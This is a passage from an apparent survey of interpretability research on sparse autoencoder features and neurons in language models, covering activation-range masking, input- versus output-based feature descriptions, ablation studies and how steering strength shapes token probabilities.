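In the paper's own tests, range masking was not always the best way to isolate a class. The researchers also steered Llama away from each AG-News topic by subtracting a multiple of one direction, the difference between the average activations for that topic and for the others. For two of the four topics, steering removed at least as much of the target as range masking did and reduced accuracy on the other topics by only 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for range masking. Steering failed almost completely on another topic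 and raised perplexity more than range masking did. Where steering worked, the topic was easier to separate along a direction combining many neurons than within the ranges of individual neurons.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about a neuron's meaning from a range. NeuronLens gives every neuron it examines a range for every class, even if the neuron's activation doesn't depend on topic. The range for "sport" is where the neuron's activation usually falls on sports articles, so a neuron can have this range without responding to sport. Concepts outside the preset classes get no range.

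Haider and colleagues give some examples of meaning changing with activation strength. Science and technology articles near the middle of one neuron's range are about computer chips, while those near the top include Wi-Fi subscription plans and a phone company's share price, which suggests a shift towards business. The evidence at the lower end is less convincing. The paper labels it "World / Sports", partly because of an article about mice that could run for hours after a genetic change and another about an IBM supercomputer beating a rival based in Yokohama. Gemini identified the themes after being given the class labels and the part of the range each set of articles came from, which may have biased it towards finding a shift.

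NeuronLens also reduced side effects when Haider and colleagues applied it to dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B. With an SAE of about 65,000 features, zeroing 59 features at all activation levels lowered accuracy on other DBPedia classes by 0.175 and raised perplexity by 6.2. Zeroing them only within the target class's activation ranges reduced the accuracy loss to 0.098 and the perplexity increase to 0.3. The features evidently do something useful outside those ranges, though the result doesn't show that each range has its own meaning.

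### Describing what a feature promotes

Zeroing a range can show that the model's output depends on it, but not what the feature contributes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe that contribution in words, using two methods that don't require finding text that activates the feature. VocabProj applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, to the feature's direction. An explainer then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange raises the feature's activation to a high value on 32 random passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most.

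To test whether a description matched a feature's effect on the output, the researchers had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they raised the feature's activation. They did the same with two random features, then asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Across SAEs and neurons from several models, descriptions based on top-activating examples were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, while output-based descriptions were better at identifying its effects. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence worked best overall. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

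The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 dictionary features by hand, using only features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one. For the remaining 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as in the "trade war" example.

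A longer description that covers both a feature's inputs and its outputs may still miss some of the concepts that activate it. The input test only checks whether five sentences that fit the description activate the feature more, on average, than five that don't. For the A and B neuron, the descriptions "A" and "B" would each pass. The output test raises each feature to four strengths but gives the judge all the resulting text together, so it cannot show whether the effect changes with strength.

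Output descriptions can also help researchers find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took dictionary features that had never fired in the dataset behind Neuronpedia and tested each with about 1,600 prompts based on the tokens it promotes or suppresses. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features from the model's main pathway between layers and 9% of those from its MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and a single token. Some features might have fired by chance over so many attempts, but the result shows that a feature can appear "dead" because the dataset lacks the right input.

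In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature on how well it captures a pattern in the input and how clearly it affects the output. They also find that few features score highly on both. Steering was two to three times as effective when they excluded features with low output scores.

### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder weights with the language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens. This comparison suggests which tokens activate the feature. To find which tokens the feature promotes, they project its decoder direction onto the output vocabulary, as VocabProj does.

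Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten leading tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominate its scores. On average, about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed on the output side, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. This share depends heavily on the thresholds for the three measures, so it is not an estimate of how many features are meaningful. Liu and Deng set each threshold so that half the features in one layer would pass it. In that layer, 12.5% of features would pass all three if the measures were independent, and 50% would if the measures agreed completely.

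The pattern across layers is more informative, since it changed little with different thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features had clear input tokens, but almost none had clear output tokens. This reversed in later layers, and over half of the features in the last layer had clear output tokens. An output description would therefore be of little use for most early features, and an input description might reveal little about late ones. In Gemma, a feature's input and output tokens agree more, partly because the model uses the same token representations for both.

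Other features may matter mainly for their effect on attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a model uses. A list of the tokens a feature promotes would not show this role. Liu and Deng identified features whose directions should strongly affect the next layer's queries or keys, the vectors that attention compares to select tokens. In each test, ablating the query features changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much, by the median, as ablating comparison features. For the key features, the change was at least 9 times as large.

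Even features with the same description can have different effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on only one token of the vocabulary, so it is clear what activates them. Ablating one usually lowered the model's logit for that token. But in one family of SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time, apparently because other features compensated. In another family trained on the same model, the features mattered more. An accurate description of what activates a feature therefore does not show that the model depends on it.

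### Connecting the input to the output

DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, writes descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. It tests the first description on matching and near-miss prompts, and the second against the logits that change when it raises the feature's activation. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the third description. DAFI then revises whichever part fails, for up to ten rounds.

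DAFI's output descriptions scored an average of 66.7% on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The score measures how much of the increase in logits a description covers, with a penalty for including tokens that the feature suppresses. The comparison favours DAFI because it revises its descriptions to raise this score, while TokenChange writes one description without revising it.

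Of the 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, only 29% had the same meaning for input and output. One of these responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 64%, the two meanings were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The other 7% had no established connection between the two meanings. One of these responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

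These figures depend on how the judge separates "the same" from "related", and a stricter or looser judge could move many features between the groups. "Tourism" is a reasonable description of a feature that promotes tourist destinations, and a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" could pass as a truck feature for most purposes. Input descriptions fail most clearly in cases such as a feature that responds to "alone" but promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", because raising its activation would not make a model write about solitude.

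DAFI also helped choose features for steering. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, selecting features by its descriptions did 30.5% better than using Arad and colleagues' output score and 23.2% better than not filtering. The output-score filter therefore did about 6% worse than no filtering, although Arad and colleagues had reported large gains from it. How well filtering by output effect works seems to depend on the set of concepts or the steering procedure.

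### Whether weak activations affect the output

A weak activation can change the output more than a strong one, because the effect per unit of activation can vary between inputs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1.0 on one token, where each unit changes the output by 0.1, and an activation of 0.2 on another, where each unit changes it by 1.0. The stronger activation changes the output by 0.1 and the weaker one by 0.2. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically: the estimated effect of an ablation includes a term for average activation plus a covariance that can be positive or negative.

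Experiments confirm that a feature's activation strength is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features that the researchers had selected for a task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera ran repeated ablations on 89 candidate features for a grammatical task in GPT-2, and only six passed a test of whether they were necessary.

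These comparisons are between features, and there is less evidence about weak activations themselves. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses gradients to estimate how much each active feature influences the output, and suggests that only a few weakly active features have any influence. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends ignoring activations below a minimum because a small one probably means that the feature has not detected anything. That argument concerns only the input, since a feature that activates by mistake still adds its direction to the layer.

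None of these experiments compares the same feature's effects at weak and strong activations on ordinary text. Liu and Deng ablate each feature on the prompt that activates it most, and DAFI by default intervenes at the token where the activation is highest. NeuronLens zeroes one range at a time, but each range belongs to a class and may include both weak and strong activations. In image networks, masking the weakest range changed nearly 10% of predictions, so weak activations in language models may also affect the output.

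A direct test would be to ablate a feature only when its activation falls in a chosen band, then measure the change in the tokens it promotes per unit of activation. If that change were about the same in every band, weak activations would be smaller versions of strong ones. If it were near zero in the lowest band, an auditor interested only in the model's behaviour could safely ignore that band.

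### How the effect changes with steering strength

Steering experiments vary strength directly, although they set it artificially. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering adds a fixed amount, M, to each token's logit for every unit of strength α. A token with probability p before steering then has a probability proportional to

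p · exp(αM)

A token's probability rises as long as its M is greater than the average M across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering raises that average, because it makes tokens with a large M more likely. Most tokens therefore rise in probability at first and then fall, and only those with the largest M keep rising.

Suppose steering towards war gives the word "war" an M of 2, "battle" an M of 1 and every other word an M of 0.

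| Strength | "war" | "battle" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

At a strength of 2, the probability of "battle" has more than tripled and exceeds that of "war". At 4, its probability is already falling. The direction is the same at every strength, but someone who observed only strong steering would conclude that it promotes just one word. Describing a feature from its most extreme effects can therefore hide part of what it does, as can using only top-activating examples.

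The simplified model assumes that each context contains a single concept, so it doesn't directly cover features that combine several. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so no single strength shows a feature's typical effect.

The rise and fall is compatible with the smoother pattern in *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which steered models between short and long time horizons. As strength increased from 0 to 1, the probability of the long horizon followed an S-shaped logistic curve almost exactly. The formula above gives this curve when there are only two options, because no third option can overtake one whose probability has been rising. Small changes in strength have the most effect near the middle of the curve, where the two options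 are about equally likely, and very little at either end.

Very strong steering can cause effects unrelated or only loosely related to the target. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the researchers steered a model towards following the system's instructions when these conflicted with the user's. In one case, strong steering produced an answer that passed the automatic check but had a distorted meaning, with negations the instruction had not asked for. An output description based on such text could include side effects the feature never has at its natural strengths.
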